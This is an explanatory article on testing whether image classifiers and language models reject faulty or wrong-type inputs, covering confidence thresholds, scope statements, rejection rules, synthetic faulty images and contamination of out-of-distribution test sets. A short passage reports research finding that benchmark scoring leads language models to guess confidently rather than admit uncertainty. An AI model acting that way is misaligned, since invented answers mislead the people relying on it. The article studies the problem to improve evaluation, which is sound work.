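# Testing whether AI models reject faulty and wrong-type inputs

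## What these tests check and why models answer bad inputs

AI models in everyday use receive inputs that nobody designed them to handle, such as the wrong file, a blank image, or a question about something that does not exist. A rejection test measures how a model responds to such inputs. The tester mixes inputs that have a correct answer with inputs that have none, then counts how often the model answers the first kind and declines the second.

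*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads chest X-rays and gives a probability to each of 15 labels, comprising 14 abnormalities and "no finding". When the researchers gave it an X-ray of a foot, it returned "no finding", which a doctor would read as a healthy chest. A separate check attached to the classifier rejected the image because the highest probability was 0.541, below the required minimum of 0.768. In a larger test, a combination of four such checks rejected all 400 X-rays of bones and limbs, but also rejected 14 of 400 chest X-rays.

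A chest X-ray is a *valid input* for this model because it is the kind of input the model is meant to handle and it has a correct answer. A blurred or unusual chest X-ray is still valid if it has a correct answer. The foot X-ray is a *faulty sample*, meaning a test input with no correct answer within the model's task. Some faulty samples are broken, missing, meaningless or contradictory. Others, like the foot X-ray, are intact but belong to another task, and these are called *wrong-type inputs*. *Rejection* is any output in which the system declines to treat the input as answerable, such as an error code, an "unknown" label or a plain sentence. Answering a faulty sample is a *missed rejection*, and declining a valid input that the system would have got right is a *false rejection*.

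Wrong-type inputs turn up in hospitals. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, point out that staff label and file X-rays partly by hand, so when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, they can send a knee X-ray to a lung model by mistake. If the model then reports an urgent lung problem, the knee X-ray moves up the queue and a patient with a collapsed lung waits longer. Ordinary photographs are less likely to reach the model, since they do not pass through a radiology department's image system, but testers use them too. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) tested a chest X-ray model on natural images, pictures of symbols and text, and X-rays of other bones.

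### Why a classifier has to answer

An ordinary image classifier can only answer with a class from a fixed list. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs works as if no other classes existed. Given a picture of a teapot, it will return "cat" or "dog".

The last step of the calculation enforces this. For each class the network computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into shares:

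share of class *y* = e^(logit of *y*) / (sum of e^(logit) over all the classes)

Every share is positive, and together they add up to one. Suppose a three-class model produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The first class gets 54.6/58.3, or about 94%, and the other two get about 5% and 2%. No share is left over for "none of these". The shares depend only on the logits, so if a holiday photograph produces 4, 1 and 0, the first disease still gets about 94%.

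Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might have helped identify bad inputs. Only the differences between logits matter, so −6, −9 and −10 give the same 94% as 4, 1 and 0, even though every score is much lower. Because the exponential function grows so fast, modest differences between logits become large differences between shares. Raising the first logit from 4 to 6 takes its share from 94% to 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cite this growth as a reason classifiers so often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

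Classifiers that don't use softmax can also accept bad inputs. The chest X-ray classifier that Wollek and colleagues tested scores each label separately, because an X-ray can show several diseases at once. It uses the sigmoid, a function that maps each logit to a number between zero and one, and the numbers don't have to add up to one. The model could therefore have effectively rejected an image by giving every label, including "no finding", a score near zero. Instead, it accepted every X-ray of a hand, arm or other body part, and Wollek and colleagues report that it classified all of them as lung disease. A classifier without a rejection rule accepts everything, but that doesn't explain why this one predicted disease. Wollek and colleagues suspect that the model's predictions presuppose a chest, since it was trained only on chest X-rays. If they are right, the closed-set assumption comes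 from the training data as well as the formula, and changing the formula alone will not remove it.

### A threshold on confidence

The easiest remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and check the highest probability it assigns to any class. This *maximum softmax probability* is the simplest confidence score, a number meant to be higher for inputs on which the model can be trusted. *Igeood* (2022) describes a version in which the system rejects inputs that score at or below a *rejection threshold* and accepts the rest. The three-class example above, with its top probability of 94%, is accepted at a threshold of 0.90 and rejected at 0.95.

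*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) sets the rejection threshold using only valid inputs. It places the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary test images that the classifier labels correctly score high enough to pass. With 1,000 such images, the 50 with the lowest scores are wrongly rejected. Letting 99% pass would reduce the false rejections to 10, but more faulty samples would also pass.

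All this helps only if faulty samples get lower scores, and the early evidence was discouraging. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly changed images at random and kept the one a classifier scored highest for each class. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced static that a network trained to read handwritten digits labelled as a digit with 99.99% confidence. A larger network, which sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, resisted static better. Its median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes still reached 99%. Regular patterns fooled it much more effectively, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations.

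Nguyen and colleagues called the results "fooling images". They argue that an image needs only the features that set one class apart from the others to fool a network. The image classified as a baseball, for example, had red stitching on white. They also tried adding a class for fooling images and retraining. The retrained digit networks recognised the old fooling images, but evolution still produced new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds.

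No usable threshold stops an image that scores 99.99%, but those images came from a deliberate search for high scores, unlike a misfiled X-ray. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested inputs that nobody had optimised. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, the top share averaged 91%, but a randomly chosen real digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. (This figure is called the AUROC, and 50% would be chance.) Typed letters were harder than noise to tell from handwritten digits, with an average top share of 92% and an AUROC of 85%. When a classifier of small colour photographs received pictures of unfamiliar scenes, the average top share was 72% and the AUROC was 95%.

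The absolute score is therefore misleading, but the ranking of scores is still informative, so the threshold has to be based on the scores of valid inputs. Even a cut-off of 90% would probably have let much of that noise through.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection", the task of spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. The survey still calls their five-year-old baseline "nontrivial to surpass", and Spratling uses that baseline as the rejection rule in his benchmark. But it would be risky to rely on the baseline everywhere, because a similar method that uses the highest logit had an average AUROC of only 73% on the X-rays of Wollek and colleagues.

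### Why language models guess

A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so it can reply "I don't know" or "this is not a chest X-ray". *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that needed training to reject unsuitable inputs. Its developers added a small set of refusal examples to the training data, pairing ordinary photographs, other kinds of scan, trivia questions and random typing with a stock reply that the model specialises in chest X-rays.

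Ordinary training and testing encourage models to answer bad inputs instead of rejecting them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

Kalai and colleagues trace the habit to two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out from other facts, so a model that has seen too little of them invents plausible answers. In a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of such errors is roughly at least the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least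 about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors.

Later training could correct this, but developers choose models largely by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* on average and declining scores zero, so guessing raises its expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

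The same arithmetic can apply during training. In reinforcement learning, a reward steers a model towards better answers. For short questions, the standard reward is one for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a reward of one for admitting uncertainty as well. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions in one test set and 27.5% in another, with a relative loss of accuracy below 15%. It could have earned this reward on every question by never answering, but training also penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and it incurred a smaller penalty by still giving the answers it was sure of. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate values cut wrong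 answers considerably without severe harm to performance, particularly in larger models.

These experiments make a good case that incentives matter, but they use questions that have answers. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday has not necessarily learned to detect a question that makes no sense. The scoring problem still applies to faulty inputs. A benchmark that contains only answerable questions cannot give credit for rejection, so a model can rank first on it without ever declining to answer.

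### Five kinds of test data

Image classification has the same gap, and Spratling built his benchmark to close it. Most earlier work tested one kind of difficulty at a time, whereas he tests the same classifier on five kinds of image. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the five kinds are as follows.

| Kind | What the classifier receives | Right response |
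|---|---|---|
| Clean | The standard test photographs | The correct label |
| Corrupted | The same photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage | The correct label |
| Adversarially perturbed | The same photographs with tiny changes, computed to make the classifier err | The correct label |
| Novel class | Textures, house numbers, and objects from classes outside the ten | Rejection |
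| Unrecognisable | Random pixels, random blobs, scrambled photographs | Rejection |

Clean, corrupted and perturbed images are valid inputs. Novel classes are wrong-type inputs, and unrecognisable images are faulty because they show nothing.

Although perturbed images are attacks, Spratling argues that a classifier should label them correctly, because each image still belongs to a known class and the change may be too slight for a person to see. Some earlier measures count rejecting these images as a success, so a classifier can score well under them by rejecting a large share of the perturbed images it receives. Spratling's criterion is whether an image belongs to a class the classifier knows, regardless of how far the image lies from the training data. A classifier should therefore label a known object in an unfamiliar style and reject an unknown object even if it looks much like the training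 images.

The five kinds of input belong in one test because improving a network's results on one kind can worsen them on another. A network that tolerates blur and odd lighting may also accept more objects it was not trained on, while a strict rejection rule may reject blurred photographs along with the noise. Spratling therefore applies a single threshold to all five, as a system in real use would have to. Leaving out a kind can hide the worst failures, because the networks he tested almost always did worst on the perturbed or the unrecognisable images.

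## Deciding which inputs the model should reject

A tester has to write down what the model is for before collecting any test data, because the same picture can be valid for one task and faulty for another. Spratling gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen. A classifier that names objects should label it "phone", even if its training photographs showed no broken phones, but a system that looks for defects should flag it as abnormal.

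A model that detects fractures in wrist X-rays might receive a photograph of a wrist, a slice from a CT scan, a knee X-ray, a blank file, a wrist X-ray turned on its side, or an X-ray of a child's wrist. It should reject some of these and answer others.

### Writing the scope statement

A scope statement lists the conditions that every valid input meets, along with the answers the model can give. For the wrist model it might read:

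- The input is one readable image file.
- The image is a plain X-ray, in any orientation.
- It shows a human wrist.
- The patient may be of any age.
- The details in the file match the request, including left or right.
- The answer is "fracture" or "no fracture".

The blank file fails the first condition, the photograph and the CT slice fail the second, and the knee fails the third. The sideways X-ray and the child's wrist meet all the conditions. A radiologist might well find a fracture on the CT slice, but it is still a faulty sample because this model's task is to read plain X-rays.

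The child's wrist X-ray is valid only because of the condition on age. Children's bones have growth plates, strips of cartilage that look dark on an X-ray and can resemble a fracture. Developers who trained the model on adults could reasonably write "adults only", which would make the same X-ray faulty. They should set the age condition before they see any results, or they will be tempted to exclude whichever patients' X-rays the model misreads.

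Safety engineers use similar documents. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) calls the permitted uses of an AI component its "target application scope" and warns that developers often can't guarantee that people will stay within it. No one can collect a representative sample of everything outside that scope, so testers can't get an absolute detection rate. They can still measure how often a detector wrongly rejects valid inputs and compare detectors on chosen faulty samples.

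Checking a specific condition can partly avoid this problem. In the paper's example, vehicles outside Germany make up half of all out-of-scope cases, and a check catches 99% of them. That check alone catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases, but this figure depends on the estimate of one half being accurate. For the wrist model, a comparable check would read the body part recorded in the file, although hospital staff enter some of those records by hand and make mistakes.

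### From the scope to kinds of fault

To turn such a list into tests, software testers have long divided the possible inputs into groups that the program should handle alike, called equivalence classes, and tested a few members of each. A form that asks for a month as a number has one valid class, the whole numbers from 1 to 12. Its *invalid equivalence classes* are numbers below 1, numbers above 12, and entries that aren't whole numbers. Testing 14 after 13 adds little, because both belong to the same class.

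Testers can find the invalid classes for the wrist model by negating each condition in the scope statement. Where possible, each faulty sample should break only one condition. If a tester sends a knee X-ray in a damaged file and the system rejects it, the result doesn't show whether the system would have rejected an undamaged knee X-ray.

For neural networks, the method must be adjusted to test many samples from each class. An ordinary program usually handles 13 and 14 with the same line of code. A neural network has no such line, so it may reject one knee X-ray and accept the next.

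| Kind of input | Example for the wrist model | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unreadable | A blank file with no image data | Reject, name the fault and ask for the file again |
| Wrong type of data | A photograph of a wrist, a CT slice | Reject, name the mismatch and ask for a plain X-ray |
| Novel class | A knee X-ray | Reject and ask for a wrist X-ray |
| Meaningless | An all-black picture, random static | Reject and report that the image shows nothing usable |
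| Self-contradictory | A request about the left wrist with an X-ray marked "R" | Withhold the answer, name the contradiction and ask which side is right |
| Degraded or unusual, but still valid | A sideways X-ray, a child's wrist | Answer, and report any repair |

An input contains a *novel class* when it is the right data type but shows something the model has no label for. This has its own row because, for a model that reads wrist X-rays, a knee X-ray is harder to catch than a photograph or a CT slice. A photograph is in colour and a CT file normally records what kind of scan it holds, but a knee X-ray can have the same format, size and shades of grey as a wrist X-ray. "Blank" can mean a file with no data, which any program can detect, or an all-black picture, which opens normally and reaches the model.

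### Acceptable ways to respond

Rejecting an input without explanation prevents a wrong answer but leaves the user to work out what happened. For *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with AI models in working software. Nineteen chose silent failure, the most common answer, in which a model returns a wrong result without an error or warning. Only four chose input validation, although a missing input check can cause silent failure.

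Abdelkader and colleagues propose that the model return a status code to the software that called it. They use the web codes 200 for success and 500 for problems such as invalid input or an attack. Since 500 covers both, the system also needs a message that correctly names the fault. If the system rejects a knee X-ray for showing the wrong body part but reports an "unreadable file", staff will probably send the same X-ray again.

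Asking for the right input works when somebody is there to supply it. In an automatic overnight queue, the system should pass the case to a radiologist instead.

Repairing the input is acceptable when only one correction is plausible and the system reports what it changed. Turning a sideways X-ray upright loses no information, but labelling it "left" because the request form mentions the left wrist is a guess, and a doctor could treat the wrong arm as a result. An unreported repair also hides the cause, so nobody fixes the machine that keeps turning the images. The tester should write down the acceptable responses for each class of input in advance, so that two people marking the same reply give it the same mark.

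### The scope-based rule

Researchers disagree about what makes a rejection correct. Under the *scope-based rule*, the model should reject every input outside the written scope and answer all others.

The rule's main advantage is that it gives all models a single answer key. The tester can write the key before the model exists, and a hospital can use it to compare two products on the same images. The rule works best for the misfiled knee X-ray, which a wrist model should reject however good it is.

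The rule works poorly for inputs that are within scope but illegible. If a patient moves during a wrist X-ray and the image is blurred, a correct answer still exists, because the wrist is either broken or not and a second X-ray may reveal which. The rule therefore requires the model to answer and counts a request for another X-ray as a mistake, though a careful radiologist might make the same request. Spratling makes the same point about a letter in terrible handwriting, which a text-reading system should be free to reject.

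The developers could require the image to be legible, but they would struggle to say where legibility ends. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small test photographs in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and finally 38%. None of these steps is an obvious cut-off, and the researchers ask whether one of the most washed-out pictures still shows a dog. They object to having people draw the line, because the images people find hard aren't necessarily the ones a network gets wrong.

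### The error-based rule

The *error-based rule* avoids the problem by asking whether this particular model would get the input wrong. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

*D_f* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x*, and Ω(*x*) is the true answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. This "model scope" is a property of the finished model, whereas people decide the written scope beforehand.

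Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use the same idea to mark each test image +1 if the classifier labels it correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The system should reject the −1 images. Images from novel classes always get −1 because none of the classifier's labels fits them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, want the system to reject any prediction that doesn't match human expectations. In practice, they compare the prediction with the label people gave the image, so their criterion is the same as Averly and Chao's. When the output is a measurement, an exact match is unrealistic, so *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, requires the model to be "acceptably accurate".

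The strongest argument for this rule is that a model can misread an ordinary wrist X-ray, and a missed fracture harms the patient just as much when the image was within scope. To see how many errors a perfect scope check would leave, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that rejected every novel-class image and accepted every ordinary test image. Across 18 experiments, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, and every error it missed was on an ordinary image. That percentage depends on the mix of images and the classifier's accuracy, so it won't apply to a hospital, but even a perfect scope check will miss the errors that any classifier makes within its scope.

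The rule also handles degraded images sensibly. Zhu and colleagues argue that rejecting all of them would be as unreasonable as accepting all of them, since a classifier labels some reliably and mislabels others. Averly and Chao say that a robust classifier should label a sketch of a familiar object, while a weak classifier should reject it.

The drawback of the error-based rule is that the answer key changes with every model. Suppose model A correctly reads 70 of 100 X-rays of children's wrists, and model B correctly reads 95. Both models should answer all 100 under the scope-based rule, but under the error-based rule A should reject 30 and B should reject 5, and the tester has to mark the whole set again after every update. A language model that words its answers differently each time may not even have a stable key. Used alone, the error-based rule also gives full marks to a useless model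 that misreads and rejects every X-ray.

Changing which inputs the model should reject can reverse a comparison between two methods. Zhu and colleagues compared the maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a newer score based on the network's gradients, by how many images of unfamiliar classes each let through. The maximum softmax probability did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when the system was supposed to accept every ordinary test image, but 16.55% better when it was supposed to accept only those the classifier labelled correctly. The first standard had penalised it for giving low scores to images that the classifier got wrong.

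The error-based rule also needs a written scope when a model gives yes-or-no answers. If the wrist model receives an X-ray of a healthy knee and returns "no fracture", the statement is true. Guérin and colleagues reason that a model can't be correct about a novel class. This is clearly true when the labels are "cat" and "dog" and the picture shows a frog, but it holds for the wrist model only because the scope statement excludes knees. Without a written scope, the rule would count lucky answers to faulty samples as correct.

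*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) suggests a different reason for rejection, which would also cover predictions that are correct by luck. Its proposed monitor checks inside the network for the features that its predictions normally rely on, and discards the prediction if they are absent, even when the image looks valid and the output is confident. This could work well as a safeguard, but it is a poor standard for deciding which test inputs the model should reject, because a tester would first have to work out which features the network uses.

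### Using both rules

The two rules work well together if the written scope is applied to faulty samples and the model's own errors to valid inputs. The model should then reject every faulty sample, whatever it would have answered, and rejecting a valid wrist X-ray that it would have misread counts as proper handling, not as a false rejection. Spratling's benchmark gives credit this way, and *TrustLoRA* (2025) uses the name "failure detection" for a task with the same aim, where the system accepts only correctly classified inputs from known classes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also argue for jointly testing how well a model detects outliers and its own errors. They found that classifiers were substantially more reliable with two confidence scores than with one.

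To apply the combined rule, the tester must record the answer the model would have given to each input the system rejects. The tester should also report the total number of valid inputs the system declined. If the scope statement covers children's wrists and the system declines 30 out of 100, the product doesn't do what its makers promised, even if every rejection was correct.

### What European law requires

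The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 15(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". This requirement covers problems within the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. It seems to include human errors such as a clerk filing a knee X-ray as a wrist X-ray.

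The paragraph calls for technical and organisational measures, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as options. It doesn't mention rejection, so it doesn't specify whether to use the scope-based or error-based rule, or set a maximum rate of missed rejections. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs it covers, so a scope statement would help here too. The Article doesn't specify measurement methods, but it requires the European Commission to encourage their development. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

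The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under EU product safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group, so the later date probably applies to a wrist-fracture model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* also allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection. A system already on the market when its date arrives generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

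## Building a test set from valid and faulty samples

With a scope statement and a list of fault kinds, a tester can start collecting samples. For an image classifier, testers usually set aside valid images, add images of novel classes from other collections, and generate some images that show nothing. The hard part is making sure that the faulty images really are faulty, and that a model can't spot them by some incidental feature that comes from how the tester obtained them.

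### Valid samples

The valid images must be new to the model, because a model may do unusually well on images it trained on. Researchers normally use the test images that come with a standard collection, as Spratling does. A hospital has to divide up its own X-rays, and should keep all of each patient's X-rays in either the training data or the test. Otherwise the model could train on one X-ray of a broken wrist and be tested on the follow-up, where it might recognise the wrist.

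The set also needs unusual valid images, because these are the valid images a model is most likely to reject. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, give the example of a model that tells dogs from cats. If its training images include cocker spaniels and labradors but no Shih Tzus, it may reject a Shih Tzu as foreign, even though it is a dog. To avoid this, the researchers put every breed in both the training and the test images. By the same reasoning, the wrist model's training and test images should both include children's wrists and X-rays from each make of machine.

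### Novel classes and synthetic images

Spratling takes images of novel classes from three other collections for each network. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, receives pictures of clothing, Japanese characters, and letters from many other alphabets. He uses four methods to create unrecognisable images.

| Kind | How to make it | What it keeps of a valid image |
|---|---|---|
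| Randomised phase | Split a valid image into waves, shift each wave at random, and add them up again | The balance of broad shading and fine detail, but no shapes |
| Shuffled pixels | Move every pixel of a valid image to a random place | Every colour in the same amount, but no shapes or textures |
| Blobs | Fill an image with random dots, blur it, and black out all but the brightest patches | Nothing except the size |
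| Uniform noise | Give every pixel a random value | Nothing except the size |

The first recipe uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of regular light and dark stripes with its own width, direction, strength and phase. The phase sets where the bright stripes fall. Edges appear where many waves line up, so randomizing the phases removes the outlines and leaves a cloudy pattern.

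Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, specify exactly how to make blob images. They set each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, to full brightness (1) with a probability of 70% and otherwise to zero. They then blur the image and set every value below 0.75 to zero. Since the values average 0.7, only patches that are brighter than average remain, as coloured spots on a dark background.

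A test with only one kind of faulty input can be misleading. Spratling compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on images with added noise. The noise-trained network had a higher AUROC than the ordinary one on uniform noise (98.9% versus 87.6%) but a lower one on shuffled pixels (75.5% versus 92.6%).

### Obvious and subtle faults

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues imagine a model that has learned some breeds of dog, but not huskies. It would find a husky harder to reject than a swan, so a test that uses only birds will make the model look better at rejection than it is. Similarly, the wrist model would find an X-ray of an ankle harder to reject than a photograph of a swan, because the wrist and ankle both consist of long bones meeting a cluster of small ones.

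A model that can reject images of ankles may still accept a blank image, so easy cases belong in the test set too. A broken or covered camera can easily produce blank images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on photographs from 64 novel classes and on 17 simple kinds of synthetic image, with thresholds that let 95% of valid images pass. One detector, ViM, uses the network's output and also checks for unusual activity inside the network. With a network trained on a large image collection, ViM missed 32.6% of the novel-class photographs on average, compared with 51.9% for a simpler method, the maximum softmax probability. But ViM accepted every all-white image and 46% of the plain grey ones, while the maximum softmax probability method rejected them all.

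The best detector on the novel-class photographs, the *Mahalanobis detector*, compares the network's internal activity with its average activity for each known class. With the same network, it missed 27.5% of these photographs on average and passed the blank-image tests. But it missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often misclassified as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which the network misclassified as bagels. The detector would have scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on a test made only of blank images and noise.

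Testers can also be wrong about which faults are obvious. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues classed handwritten digits as an easy case and photographs from CIFAR-10 as a hard one. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis detector caught 41% of the CIFAR-10 photographs but only 19% of the digits. The labels "obvious" and "subtle" describe how a fault looks to people, so they help testers vary a test set but are a poor guide to which faults a detector will catch.

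### "Foreign" images that contain a known class

An image from a novel class counts as a faulty sample only if nothing in it belongs to a class the model knows. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They inspected 400 random images from each of 12 test sets that researchers had used as images outside those classes, and ignored the unclear ones. Several of these sets draw on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K.

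| Test set | What it holds | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Outdoor and other scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the known ones | 53.4% |
| SSB-Hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K images, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Randomly chosen ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
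| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an older ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Objects with 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that a classifier labelled confidently | 20.2% |
| Textures, four classes removed | The same, without bubbles, honeycombs, cobwebs and spirals | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs that human labellers marked as foreign | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

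Some of this contamination comes from overlapping class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. The rest comes from objects that happen to be in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky" or a zebra in one labelled "striped". Comparing class names catches only the first kind, which is why removing four classes from Textures lowered its contamination rate by less than six percentage points.

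Contamination with known classes can make a good detector score badly. If 57% of the images in a set show known classes, a detector that accepts only those images is always right, but the test records a missed-rejection rate of 57%. Contamination can also favour the weaker of two models. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network confidently labelled the oranges in the background, and the test counted a missed rejection. A weaker network labelled the animal a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the system rejected the image, which the test counted as a success. On the Species set, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector had apparently failed to reject showed a known class. Spratling's benchmark uses Textures and ImageNet-O for its ImageNet classifiers, so some of the errors it counts there are probably correct answers.

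The remedy is to look at every image, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for their test set, NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Since nobody can keep all 1,000 known classes in mind, they displayed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image. They removed an image if an object from a known class was even partly visible, if they couldn't decide, or if the labeled object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They argue that no program can replace this work, because a program that could find the difficult cases would already have solved the problem that the test set poses.

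The wrist model needs the same check. X-rays of hands usually show the wrist as well, so many of them would be valid under the scope statement, even though they seem a natural choice of novel class.

### Differences that give the source away

A novel-class image can make a poor test if something other than its content sets it apart from the valid images. Suppose the valid wrist X-rays come from one hospital and the novel knee X-rays come from another, whose machine adds a white border. A detector could reject every knee X-ray in the test set because of the border, but accept one from the first hospital.

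Resizing has caused this problem in well-known test sets. CIFAR photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink the larger images they take from other sources. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, picks single pixels from the original. Shrinking a 256 × 256 image to 32 × 32 this way keeps one pixel in 64, which breaks up thin lines and leaves edges jagged, an effect called aliasing. *CSI* (2020) reports that two of the most popular foreign sets, resized versions of ImageNet and of a collection of scenes called LSUN, contained artificial noise from faulty resizing. A simple statistic computed from the image data was enough to detect them, but it no longer worked once the researchers had made new versions with a correct resizing operation.

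*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) describes a direct test in which researchers shrank the same LSUN photographs by several methods. The detectors' results varied widely, and nearest-neighbour resizing produced unusually few missed rejections. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also reports severe aliasing from linear interpolation, and its researchers switched to Lanczos, a more elaborate method. Spratling resizes with bilinear interpolation, which may cause aliasing, depending on whether the program smooths the image before shrinking it. Researchers still use shrunken scene photographs as foreign images, for example in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026).

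Networks can learn a lot from such traces. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers shrank photographs, enlarged them to their original size, and took the difference between the original and resized versions, which left little except the distortion. Networks trained on these differences identified which collection a photograph came from with 88% to 89% accuracy, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on the normal photographs.

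The safest approach is to make the faulty image from a valid one. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) uses this approach in a related field, the detection of AI-generated pictures. An earlier detector had learned to associate traces of shrinking with real photographs and traces of enlarging with fakes, because the real photographs in its training data were larger. The researchers instead made each fake from a real photograph, at the same resolution. Images with shuffled pixels or randomised phase already match their source images in resolution. For images that aren't made from a valid one, Bitterwolf and colleagues copied the sizes and file formats of randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

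This doesn't work for a knee, so the tester should get wrist and knee X-rays from both hospitals and put all of them through the same resizing, colour conversion and compression. The tester can then train a small classifier on features unrelated to the body part, such as file size, average brightness and resizing distortion. If it separates the wrists from the knees much better than chance, a model could use those differences to reject the knees without recognising the body part.

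The tester should remove only the differences between valid and faulty samples that would be absent in use. A holiday photograph sent to the wrist model would arrive in colour, so it is acceptable for the system to reject it for that reason.

Taking valid and foreign images from the same collection, as in the ImageNet-OOD test set, also limits such differences. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ImageNet-OOD holds 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, and people checked that none showed an ImageNet-1K class. This check was needed because all five ImageNet-21K sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined had contamination rates of 20% or more.

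### Keeping the final test separate from tuning

Developers also use faulty samples before the final test, to choose between detectors, adjust a detector's settings, or train the network. *Outlier exposure*, for example, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all the classes when it receives a foreign image. If the same kinds of fault then appear in the final test, a good result may mean only that the system has learned those kinds. Spratling applies one threshold to all his test data and criticises methods that researchers tune separately for each foreign collection.

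Urrea-Castaño and colleagues propose a way of splitting the data that prevents this. With five parts, it works as follows:

1. Divide the valid images so that each part has the same proportions of every class.
2. Assign each faulty class as a whole to one part, so that all the knees are in one and all the elbows in another.
3. Train and tune the system on four parts, and test it on the fifth.
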